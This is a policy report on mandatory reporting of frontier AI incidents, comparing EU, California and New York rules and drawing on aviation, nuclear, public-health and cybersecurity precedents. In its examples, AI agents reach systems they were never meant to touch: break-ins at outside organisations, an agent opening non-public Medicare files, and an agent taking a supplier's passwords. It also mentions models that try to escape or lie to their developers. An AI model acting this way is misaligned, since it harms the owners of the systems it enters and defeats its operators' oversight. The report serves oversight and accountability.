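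Authorities do not need 800 separate reports. Under the EU's code, signatories can cover similar serious incidents in one report, and are asked to include any relevant "individual or aggregate data on near misses". A developer could likewise send a quarterly count of near misses, grouped by the safeguard that failed, and describe only the worst in detail. A weakness of the EU's approach is that regulators receive data on near misses only through reports on serious incidents, so a developer that had 800 near misses and no serious incident would have no report to include them in.

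Critics also find the term "near miss" too vague, since almost anything could have caused harm if enough else had gone wrong. An older classification of 100 cases in the AI Incident Database supports them, with 41 marked as having caused harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear or unknown. People reviewing a finished case often cannot tell which it was, and an engineer in the middle of one will not do much better. However, definitions based on actual harm are vague too. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies the difficulty of applying the Act's severity threshold uniformly as a key problem. Drafters could avoid much of the guesswork by defining near misses by an observable event, such as a model reaching a computer outside its test environment, rather than by the harm that might have followed.

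Fear of blame is harder to deal with. The participants in Athens noted that companies that disclose incidents risk lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny and reputational damage. Near misses make this worse, because a developer with good monitoring will find more of them and may look more dangerous than a careless rival. According to act legal, the European Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a company about its regulator, but it won't stop customers from suing or newspapers from publishing the number of incidents it reported. The Future Society suggests that trusted intermediaries could pool reports and share them in anonymised form, as in cybersecurity. This would help, but there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one was involved.

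The Future Society recommends mandatory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses. Dixon and Frase, whose work Sidhu and colleagues discuss, would make both mandatory. The Future Society's proposal is easier on companies, but it would not have required OpenAI to report the events of 20 September. OpenAI chose to disclose them, but a less open company might not have. It would be better to require reports when a model has affected something outside its intended environment, and to leave other near misses to voluntary channels. That would make reporting compulsory for the most informative events and keep the number of reports manageable.

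### The smallest definition that would work

A definition for a basic code could read as follows. A reportable incident is any event, from training to public use, in which a frontier model:

- contributes to a death, a serious injury, or serious damage to property or essential services; or
- acts on a real computer system or person that its operators did not intend it to act on, whether or not harm follows.

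This would cover Anthropic's three break-ins, the hacking that Meta disclosed, the British institute's 10 runs, OpenAI's training run and the haulage company's agent. It would also cover Google's case if the model reached a real system. Who ran the test and whether the model had deceived anyone would not matter. When a criminal uses a model to break into a company, the target is intended, so misuse would be reportable only if it contributed to serious harm. Otherwise developers would have to report every small fraud that involved a chatbot.

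The word "intend" matters because, if the definition covered only actions that operators had not permitted, a developer could argue that a misconfigured test had permitted the model to reach the internet. Outsiders can't easily check intentions, so operators would need to write down the permitted targets before a test begins. Without that record, OpenAI could have said afterwards that it had meant its agent to query the chatbot, though a company is less likely to claim that it meant to break into a stranger's network.

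The definition would still leave out several important events. It would not cover the theft of a model's parameters until someone used the stolen copy to cause serious harm, although the theft of a frontier model would be an emergency from the first day. Drafters might reasonably add theft as a third item. Developers would also not have to report a model that tried to escape but was stopped by their own barriers, or one that lied to them without affecting any outside system. They could report some of these events voluntarily, but they would be most tempted to keep quiet about a model that lied to them.

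A basic code would leave discrimination and other rights violations to national law, and EU law already covers some of them. It would do the same with harm that builds up across millions of users without a single identifiable event. The participants in Athens disagreed about whether mass job losses caused by automation should count as a reportable harm or as the normal working of the technology. A basic code would have to leave that question open, because such losses have no clear start date.

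Some incidents that meet the definition would still go unreported because nobody at the developer noticed them. In a study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors found the rest. Many of the people who first notice a problem will work for customers or victims, so the definition has to be simple enough for a haulage company's network manager to apply.

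## Who must report an incident, and how fast

Besides defining an incident, a reporting rule should specify who reports it, what event triggers the deadline, how long the reporter has, who receives the report, what goes in it, who may read it afterwards and what happens to a company that doesn't report. Schwab and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce the duty without four of these: a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. If a company must report "promptly", for example, there is no date after which it has clearly broken the rule. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, has all four. Companies must report a breach of personal data to a named authority within 72 hours or risk a fine.

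### The rules in the EU, California and New York

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but sets no number of days. Companies that sign the code of practice accept fixed deadlines. In the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the deadline depends on the type of harm:

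- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's parameters;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights.

A company has twice as long to report a death as a hack, probably because an authority can still limit the damage from a power cut or a continuing attack in the first few days. That reasoning is weaker if a model has contributed to one death and is still giving other people the same advice.

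All four periods start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A company could know about an attack for weeks before any period starts if it hasn't connected the attack to its model. Companies must also report suspected connections, but the code doesn't specify when a suspicion counts as awareness. It also allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances", which it doesn't define.

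California requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes this as a duty on large developers, but the California Legislature applied it to all frontier developers. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

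New York chose a shorter deadline. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred. Counting from that determination could favour a company that investigates slowly, since its engineers may know that something went wrong long before its lawyers agree that the event meets the legal definition.

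| Part of the rule | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal force | Voluntary, but the AI Act's duty to report without undue delay is binding | Binding since 1 January 2026 | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Frontier developers | Developers of frontier models |
| What starts the clock | Awareness that the model was involved | Discovery of the incident | Determination that an incident occurred |
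| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | State authorities |
| Penalty for silence | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

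Developers that also sell high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, have a similar reporting duty under *Article 73* of the AI Act. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* lists deadlines of 15 days in general, ten if the system may have caused a death, and two for widespread infringements or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These reports go to national authorities, according to the page for the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Schwab and colleagues write that the EU's 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, made one class of providers report to the AI Office instead.

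The Commission has also proposed a way to reduce double reporting, so that a power company, for example, would not have to report the same blackout to two regulators. According to Latham & Watkins, companies in sectors that already have equivalent rules would report only violations of fundamental rights under Article 73 and everything else under the sector's own rules.

### Why the first report is short

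Regulators usually want a short notice quickly and a full report later. In the invented case of the haulage company, the supplier needs to change its stolen passwords on the first day, and it can do that without knowing why the agent followed the connection into its network. The developer may need weeks of reading logs and rerunning the model to find out why. If the first report had to explain the cause, the developer would have to delay the report or guess.

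Under the EU's code, the initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response, and anything the company wants the authorities to do. While the incident remains unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident being resolved and adds an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed. An incident counts as resolved only when the company has repaired the harm, if possible, and dealt with any related systemic risk.

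The initial report is still hard to produce in two days. Companies only have to report what they know, but act legal points out that they must record any missing information as missing. The Commission also expects them to track relevant information before an incident, because they may have overwritten or lost the evidence by the time they notice one. They must keep their documentation for at least five years.

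California requires much less. The developer must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it in a "short and plain statement", and say whether it was associated with internal use of the model. The law does not separately require the name of the model or the victim. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to, so California could receive a notice on day 15 and never learn the cause.

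The reporting forms are still developing. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates the EU's form for these models to 4 November 2025. Act legal noticed that the form has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which is odd because reports are filed in stages.

Sidhu and colleagues compared the Commission's approach with reporting frameworks from the OECD and from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Commission initially asks only what went wrong and the likely cause, while the other two use detailed categories from the start. The OECD, for example, asks whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether people misused it or relied on it too much. CSET asks for technical documents such as system cards, and whether the harm can be remedied.

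Detailed categories make incidents easier to compare, but they belong in the full report because a company can't fill them in reliably on the second day. The European Commission has said it wants to align its incident monitoring with the OECD's framework where possible. Sidhu and colleagues also found that the Commission asks mainly about harm to users, while the OECD includes other groups. The OECD's approach suits break-ins better, because the victims may never have used the model.

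A first notice under a basic code could fit on one page. It would name the model, describe what it did and to whom, state whether the behavior could be continuing, and list the steps taken so far. It should also give the dates when the event happened and when the developer found out. Sidhu and colleagues found that even simple dates cause confusion, since an incident's "end date" could mean the day a company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

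### The Medicare portal case

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

Whether this notice would have met the deadlines above depends mainly on when they started to run. If they ran from the event, OpenAI would have missed every one by more than two months. If they ran from discovery, the result depends on the day in August, so the table uses the first and last days of the month.

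| Deadline | Counted from the event, 18 June | Counted from discovery on 1 August | Counted from discovery on 31 August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 hours (California, imminent danger) | 83 days late | 39 days late | 9 days late |
| 2 days (EU code, infrastructure) | 82 days late | 38 days late | 8 days late |
| 72 hours (New York) | 81 days late | 37 days late | 7 days late |
| 5 days (EU code, cybersecurity) | 79 days late | 35 days late | 5 days late |
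| 10 days (EU code, death) | 74 days late | 30 days late | On time |
| 15 days (California; EU code, other harm) | 69 days late | 25 days late | On time |

The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches fits the case best, and OpenAI would have missed it whichever day in August it found out. OpenAI would have met the 15-day deadline if it found out on or after 26 August. It might have met even the 72-hour deadline if the time counted only from when it determined that the event was legally an incident, since lawyers could have reached that conclusion in September.

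These rules may not have required a report of this break-in. As with the other break-ins of 2026, nobody reported a death or injury, and opening files may not count as serious harm. Even if the EU or California had required a report, the developer would have sent it to EU or California authorities. Neither rule requires the developer to tell the foreign government whose system its model entered. An international code could add that duty.

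At least 44 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew what its agent had done. A stricter reporting deadline that starts at discovery could not have shortened that part of the delay, which depended on how well the company monitored its agents. Such a deadline can even give companies a reason to monitor poorly, since it never starts if a company doesn't read its logs and so doesn't discover the incident.

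Starting the clock at the event would also be unfair, because a company could break the rule before it had a chance to comply. It would be better to start the clock when the developer has good reason to suspect an incident, or would have had one if it had done the monitoring it promised. A code would then need to specify how often developers must check what their agents have done, at least when an agent has internet access. An authority could use the two dates in the first notice to see which companies take months to discover incidents.

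### How common reporting rules are

Schwab and colleagues have made the most detailed count of reporting rules outside the United States and China. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched legal texts and government documents from 19 countries and the EU, using the same search terms for each, and had outside experts check the results. They found 27 provisions that impose or recommend a duty to report serious incidents. They also recorded 78 "confirmed absences", which are completed searches that found no such duty. Some of the 20 jurisdictions must account for more than one absence, so 78 is not the number of countries without rules.

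Half of the jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have none at all, and France and Germany have only the EU's. Canada has recognised the value of timely reporting, though, by signing the Paris Call.

Of the 27 provisions, 19 state no consequence for failing to report, and only six set a deadline in hours or days. Only three have both a stated consequence and such a deadline. Two of these are from the EU, and the third is a Brazilian rule for courts that use generative AI. Nine provisions place the duty to report on a model's provider, but only three of those are binding and in force, all in the EU. Elsewhere, the duty usually falls on a bank, an online platform or a government body that uses AI.

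Some countries extend an older reporting system to AI. India's cybersecurity agency, for example, includes AI-assisted attacks among the events that organisations must report within six hours. Extending an existing system saves time, because the authority and its procedures are already in place. But the system keeps its original reporting criteria, so an AI incident that leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment may not need reporting, however serious it is. South Korea's guidelines for financial companies are broader than most, since they call for a report as soon as an AI incident that could threaten the financial system "may occur", but they are voluntary and cover only one sector.

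The mapping probably understates how many AI incidents must be reported, because it leaves out defence, voluntary industry commitments and laws that do not specifically address general-purpose AI. A privacy or cybersecurity law that does not mention AI might still require a hospital to report a break-in by an AI agent. But the 27 also include plans for reporting systems that governments have not yet built. The paper is a working draft, and its team used AI models to help extract provisions from much of the material.

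A second, less detailed survey had similar results. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference published its assessment of 24 countries, based on public information up to 31 August and 22 indicators grouped into six areas. Fewer than 30% of the countries, so seven at most, had "relatively stable arrangements" for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Because the indicator combines the two, a country with good incident reporting could score badly for lacking a way to share near misses. The indicator also measures whether arrangements exist, not whether companies use them. The World Internet Conference warns against treating the results as a ranking.

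The two surveys differ too much in sample and method to combine their figures, but both suggest that a short international code with a named recipient for reports and a fixed deadline would be new for most countries.

### Reports from users, employees and other developers

Customers and victims may notice an incident before the developer does, so signatories of the EU's code must tell users, businesses that build on their models and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting incidents to the company or the AI Office. They must also look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases.

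In California, any member of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. A small office could therefore read a developer's report and ignore a victim's, even though the victim has less reason to play down the damage. Sidhu and colleagues also note that there is little research on how to help people without technical knowledge make a useful report. A supplier whose passwords were stolen may not know that an AI agent took them, let alone which model the agent was built on.

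Employees can report what their company has decided to hide. California bars frontier developers from using contracts or policies to stop certain employees from going to the attorney general or federal authorities, and from punishing them if they do. These protections apply when the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

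These protections depend partly on California's definition of an incident. An engineer who saw an agent open a few files in Australia might not reasonably expect a catastrophe, and if the event wasn't a critical safety incident, the company wouldn't have broken the reporting rule by keeping quiet. The engineer could then lose the protection. A code should protect anyone who honestly and reasonably reports a suspected incident, even if it turns out not to meet the definition.

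The EU's code describes retaliation broadly, including dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad evaluations and a hostile workplace. But it lists not retaliating as one of several practices joined by "and/or", alongside anonymous staff surveys and yearly reminders about the whistleblower policy. A signatory could therefore argue that it had chosen other practices from the list.

Developers can also warn one another, and they may speak more openly to each other than to a regulator. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one company learns that agents can get around a common type of internet filter, its rivals can check their own filters the same day.

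Sharing incident information within an industry forum doesn't replace a report to an authority. A rival has no duty to warn the victim, and the public can't tell what members have shared. Companies outside the forum may face the same risks but not receive the warning. Under a code, the authority could send all developers a version of each urgent notice that omits the victim's name and any details that would help an attacker.

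### Whether to protect companies that report

A company that reports an incident may be giving evidence to people who want to sue it. Governments can offer different degrees of protection against this. The European Commission has taken a modest step by assuring companies that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal doubts whether that assurance will hold in practice.

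California also exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Foreign governments aren't on that list, which would matter in a case like the Medicare one.

India's AI governance guidelines go further, proposing a national incident database in which reporting carries no threat of penalty. An Indian advisory committee on AI in finance also recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach". Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction in their sample that had deliberately left out penalties.

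The case for strong protection is that the developer is often the only one who knows about a failed attempt. If an agent tries to enter a hospital's network and fails, the hospital may never notice. A fine for not reporting is a weak deterrent when nobody is likely to detect the omission, so other developers can learn from the failure only if the company volunteers it. Protection also has less of a downside here, because a failed attempt has no injured victim who would lose a claim.

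The case against immunity is much stronger when somebody has suffered harm. Immunity would leave victims to bear the losses from the developer's mistake, and a careless company could avoid liability just by filing a report. It would also weaken the incentive to prevent incidents. Supporters of immunity can reply that victims gain nothing from a right to sue over an incident they never hear about. Requiring the developer to tell victims would address that problem better than taking away their right to sue.

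A basic code could include a rule that courts and regulators may not use a developer's prompt and honest incident report as evidence of fault. Victims could still sue and prove their case from the developer's logs. The developer would have to preserve those logs from the day it suspects an incident, and would lose the protection if it deleted them or reported late. States would have to write this rule into their own laws, because a voluntary code can't bind courts.

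## How aviation, nuclear power, public health and cybersecurity report incidents

Governments have long had to persuade people to report their own accidents, and their methods differ by field. Aviation gives reporters the most protection and receives a very large number of reports. The nuclear treaty is the closest precedent for a short international code on AI incidents. Public health has a useful test for deciding what to report, and cybersecurity rules already cover some of the harm that AI agents can do.

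### Aviation

The people who know most about an air accident often have the most to lose by explaining it. A pilot who admits to misreading an instrument helps the investigators, but can also give a prosecutor evidence. Governments dealt with this conflict by separating accident investigations from decisions about blame. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the founding treaty of civil aviation, sets out the rules, which are maintained by the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. Under Annex 13, investigators work only to prevent future accidents. Courts can still decide who was at fault in separate proceedings.

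Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the country where an aircraft accident happens leads the investigation. It must quickly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where the airline is based. Each may send a representative. Investigators should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and aim to finish within a year. They also investigate near misses, and *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites Annex 13 as a precedent for doing so without assigning blame.

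If AI had such a rule, Australia would have led the inquiry into the OpenAI agent that opened files on the country's Medicare portal, and the United States would have had the right to take part. OpenAI would have had to hand over its logs.

Annex 13 also limits the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements outside the investigation, unless an authority decides the benefit of releasing them outweighs the harm. The system depends on each country complying, though, and some publish their reports years late or never.

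The United States has a separate system for near misses, which grew out of a crash in December 1974. A TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and nearly hit the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began receiving the reports instead. It removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to a public database.

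The FAA can still record a violation it learns of from another source, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes do not qualify for the waiver.

NASA has received more than two million reports, including about 100,000 a year recently. It is hard to tell how many crashes they have prevented, because better engines, training and collision warnings have also helped make flying far safer since 1976. The reports don't show how common a problem is, because pilots choose whether to send them. They are most useful for finding specific hazards, such as a confusing chart, that an airport or regulator can fix.

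Reports are also useless if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close to each other near that airport more than 15,000 times since October 2021. The FAA had the data on these encounters but had not recognised the danger.

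An AI version of NASA's programme could let engineers at frontier developers report near misses to a body that cannot fine their employer. It could keep almost the same conditions on immunity. A developer that promptly reported an inadvertent failure would avoid a penalty unless the failure had harmed someone. The programme would also need staff to look for patterns in the reports and a regulator that must respond to their warnings.

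### Nuclear power

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union made no public announcement until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and, at the same meeting, a second convention on emergency assistance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes both as responses to the disaster.

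The treaty is only seven pages long in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It needed the consent of three states to take effect, which it did on 27 October 1986. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* now lists 132 countries and four international organisations as parties. The parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which accepted a common duty despite the rivalry between nuclear powers.

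That duty is narrow. A state must give notice only if an accident meets all of these conditions:

- it involves one of the listed facilities or activities, such as a reactor, a waste site or the transport of nuclear fuel;
- it releases radioactive material, or is likely to;
- the material has crossed a border or may do so;
- the release could matter for radiation safety in another state.

A serious accident whose effects stay within one country therefore isn't covered. Nuclear weapons are not on the list. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (2022), a record of the parties' declarations, mentions that France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States were willing to voluntarily report other accidents that could have effects across borders.

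When an accident meets the conditions, the state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where. It can notify those countries directly or through the IAEA, which passes the information to its members and other treaty parties. The state then "promptly" sends more detail, including the assumed cause, the size and content of the release, the weather forecast, and any steps taken to protect people outside the site. It only has to send what it knows at the time, and adds to it as the emergency develops. Each country must name a contact point that is available at all times.

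The treaty protects the reporting state only by letting it provide details in confidence. It gives plant operators no immunity, since they report to their own government under national law. It sets no penalties and no deadline in hours. States can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any state may exempt itself from this when it joins, as Egypt did.

After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan provided information under Article 3, which covers voluntary notices, rather than under the compulsory clause (IAEA, 2011). Japan could have argued that its neighbours were too far away for the release to endanger them. But few accidents will clearly fall under the compulsory clause if the worst one since Chernobyl can be left out.

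Information nevertheless moved quickly. The earthquake struck at 05:46 universal time. The IAEA's seismic centre alerted the agency's emergency staff, who reached Japan's official contact point at 07:21 and posted a first message for other governments at 08:06. Thirty-seven countries other than Japan later sent radiation measurements. The IAEA runs its emergency system whether or not a state invokes the convention, so the permanent contact points and trained staff were useful even though Japan treated its notices as voluntary.

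The system worked much worse in 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. The IAEA asked its members for measurements, but no country declared an accident or admitted knowing the source. The Mayak nuclear complex in Russia, one possible source, immediately denied responsibility, and Russian officials suggested that a satellite's battery had burned up on re-entry. A Russian institute invited foreign experts to join a commission on the release. ENSREG, the group of European nuclear safety regulators, regretted that no joint conclusion was possible and stood by its own analysis of the material's origin. The levels over Europe were too low to harm health, so even a country that knew it was responsible could have claimed that the treaty did not require it to report the release.

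Most of the system's work is more routine. The IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025) counts 35 events that member states reported through its secure information system in the year to June 2025. The agency also ran 13 exercises that year. The largest was a 36-hour simulation, hosted by Romania, of a severe emergency at its Cernavodă power plant. The national authorities meet every two years to review how the two conventions work, according to the IAEA.

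*Chernobyl*, a law review note written after the disaster, recommended amending the convention to cover lesser incidents as well as accidents. This would have produced more warnings, but a broader duty might also have taken longer to negotiate and deterred some nuclear powers. The narrow treaty at least gave the IAEA a network through which countries now share more than they have to. Drafters of an AI code could also start with a narrow duty, but they should not copy the treaty's trigger for reporting. A state that had to report only when it expected significant harm in another country could keep quiet about most of the AI break-ins of 2026.

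#### The INES scale

Countries rate the seriousness of nuclear events on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which dates from 1990. The scale has seven levels, and each level is meant to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below it.

| Level | Name | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima, 2011 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
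| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 3 | Serious incident | Vandellòs, Spain, 1989 |
| 2 | Incident | Forsmark, Sweden, 2006 |
| 1 | Anomaly | A minor fault in a safety component, with plenty of protection left |

An event's rating depends on the harm to people and the environment, the loss of control over radioactive material inside the plant, and the number of safety layers that failed. Because of the last criterion, a near miss can be rated highly. The fire at Vandellòs released no radiation but was rated level 3 because it disabled several safety systems. An AI scale could rate an escape attempt by how many safeguards remained when the developer stopped it.

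Each country rates its own events, and an early rating can be badly wrong. Japan first rated Fukushima at level 4, then raised it to 5 and finally to 7, all within about a month. INES is a way to explain events to the public, and the duty to notify under the convention doesn't depend on it. An AI code should also keep notification separate from rating, so that a developer doesn't delay its first notice while it argues about the level.

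### Public health

The International Health Regulations are a binding agreement under the World Health Organization (WHO). The 1969 version covered only a short list of diseases, which did not include SARS, a new respiratory disease that appeared in southern China in November 2002. The Chinese government did not report the outbreak to the WHO until February 2003, shortly before it spread abroad. In 2005 governments rewrote the regulations to cover any event that might become an international emergency, including one with an unknown cause.

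Countries must report a few diseases without assessing them first. Gomez and colleagues point out that these include smallpox, SARS and any new type of human influenza, however few people have caught it. This is a useful precedent for reporting the theft of a frontier model's parameters.

For other events, health officials work through four questions in Annex 2 of the regulations:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
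2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the WHO. Officials can therefore report an event that is unusual and could spread before they know whether it is serious. Two officials may still disagree about what is "unusual", but they are at least considering the same questions.

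The test works fairly well for AI incidents if "public health" becomes "people, property or essential services" and "travel or trade" becomes "use of the model". The answers below are rough judgements.

| Question | Anthropic's break-ins at three organisations | OpenAI's agent on the Medicare portal | OpenAI's training run of 20 September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious effect? | Unclear | No reported harm | No |
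| Unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk of international spread? | Yes: a malicious package ran on 15 systems | Yes: the agent entered a foreign government's system | No: OpenAI stopped the run |
| Risk of restrictions? | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Result | Notify | Notify | No duty to notify |

This result is more sensible than the one under California's law, which excludes the first case and might cover only the third. The second question is the weak point, because if break-ins by AI agents became common, each one would be less unusual, and officials could stop reporting them just as the problem got worse. An AI version would need to treat a rise in similar events as unusual in itself.

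Local doctors and laboratories report to the health ministry, which reports to the WHO through a national contact point. Under the health regulations, the ministry has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 hours to notify the WHO. The reporting period in New York's rule for AI also begins only when someone has determined that an incident occurred, but unlike the health regulations, the rule sets no time limit for that determination.

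The WHO can also act on information from other sources, such as news reports and scientists. It asks the government concerned to verify the information, and the government should give an initial reply within 24 hours. An AI authority could use the same power when a victim or a journalist reports a break-in before the developer does.

Governments have often failed to meet these obligations. On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China noticed a statement on the website of Wuhan's health authority about unexplained pneumonia, later identified as Covid-19. It asked the Chinese government for information the next day and received an answer on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. The WHO could not fine China, and it could not send inspectors without China's permission. It also had a strong reason to avoid a quarrel because it needed more information from the government.

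Governments also have an economic reason to delay reporting outbreaks. In November 2021 scientists in South Africa identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and the government promptly told the WHO. Within days, Britain, the United States and the countries of the European Union had restricted travel from southern Africa. The South African government complained that other countries were punishing it for its skill in detecting variants. The regulations require countries to justify such restrictions, but the WHO cannot overturn them, and no fund compensates a country for the trade and tourism it loses by reporting.

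The regulations give the reporting country some confidentiality while the WHO assesses an event, but this doesn't help much once other countries learn of the danger. A developer would face a similar problem if it reported that its model had broken into a hospital's computer systems, because customers might leave and foreign governments might block the model. Signatories of an AI code could promise not to impose restrictions without evidence, but judging by the response to Omicron, frightened governments would probably break that promise. Penalizing concealment may work better, for example by imposing stricter limits on a model whose developer hid an incident.

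### Cybersecurity

In November 1988 a graduate student released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and disabled a sizeable part of the early internet. Administrators had no agreed point of contact for help. Within weeks, the US Defense Department funded the first computer emergency response team, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Hundreds of governments, companies and universities now have such teams. Many of these teams belong to an international association called FIRST, through which they exchange warnings and ask one another for help.

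These exchanges began voluntarily, but the law now requires many organisations to report attacks. The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health, along with some smaller ones. An organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and usually a final report within a month of that notification. In the early warning, it says whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. The reports go to the national response team or another authority, which alerts other member states if necessary.

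NIS2 counts an incident as significant if it is capable of causing severe disruption or considerable damage, even if it hasn't yet done so. Under the directive, notifying does not by itself increase an organisation's liability. The directive's main weakness so far has been slow adoption. Member states had to write it into national law by October 2024, but in May 2025 the European Commission was still pursuing 19 of them for failing to do so fully.

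A separate EU law for finance, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has more measurable criteria. According to Gomez and colleagues, these include whether a failure affects more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, lasts longer than 24 hours, reaches at least two member states or costs more than €100,000. Financial companies must also group incidents that share a root cause. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would have to add up 50 small break-ins caused by one faulty test environment, even if each might seem too minor to report on its own.

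The United States has moved more slowly. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. Organisations that run critical infrastructure will have 72 hours to report a major incident to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. These duties take effect only when CISA issues a final rule. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 but missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 to finalise it, so at the end of 2025 nobody yet had to report under the act.

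CIRCIA nevertheless contains two provisions worth copying. The 72 hours start when an organisation reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, so it can't wait until its lawyers are certain. Courts also may not admit the report itself as evidence, although victims can still sue using other records. An AI code would need similar protection, and CIRCIA's passage suggests that legislators will accept such a rule.

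Many victims of cyberattacks do not report them when they have no legal duty to do so. In January 2023 the FBI announced that it had secretly infiltrated the Hive ransomware gang. It found from the gang's records that only about a fifth of the victims had reported the attacks to law enforcement. Most of the others presumably wanted to avoid embarrassment or legal trouble, or doubted that the police could help.

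#### Disclosing flaws before attackers use them

Researchers who find a flaw in software usually practise coordinated vulnerability disclosure. They tell the maker privately and give it time to prepare a fix, often 90 days, before they publish the details. If the maker ignores them, they can ask a response team to intervene. The threat of publication gives the maker a reason to fix the flaw, and the delay protects users.

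Since 1999, most publicly known security flaws have received an identification number under a system called CVE, which recorded about 40,000 new flaws in 2024. A shared number lets a security manager in Brazil and a software maker in Germany know that they are talking about the same problem. AI developers could assign shared numbers to techniques that get past a model's refusals.

A flaw in a model, however, is often harder to fix. A software maker can usually find and replace the faulty lines of code, but an AI developer may have to retrain the model or add a filter, and a slightly reworded request may get past either fix. A fixed 90-day period would sometimes expire before anyone had a reliable fix for such a flaw.

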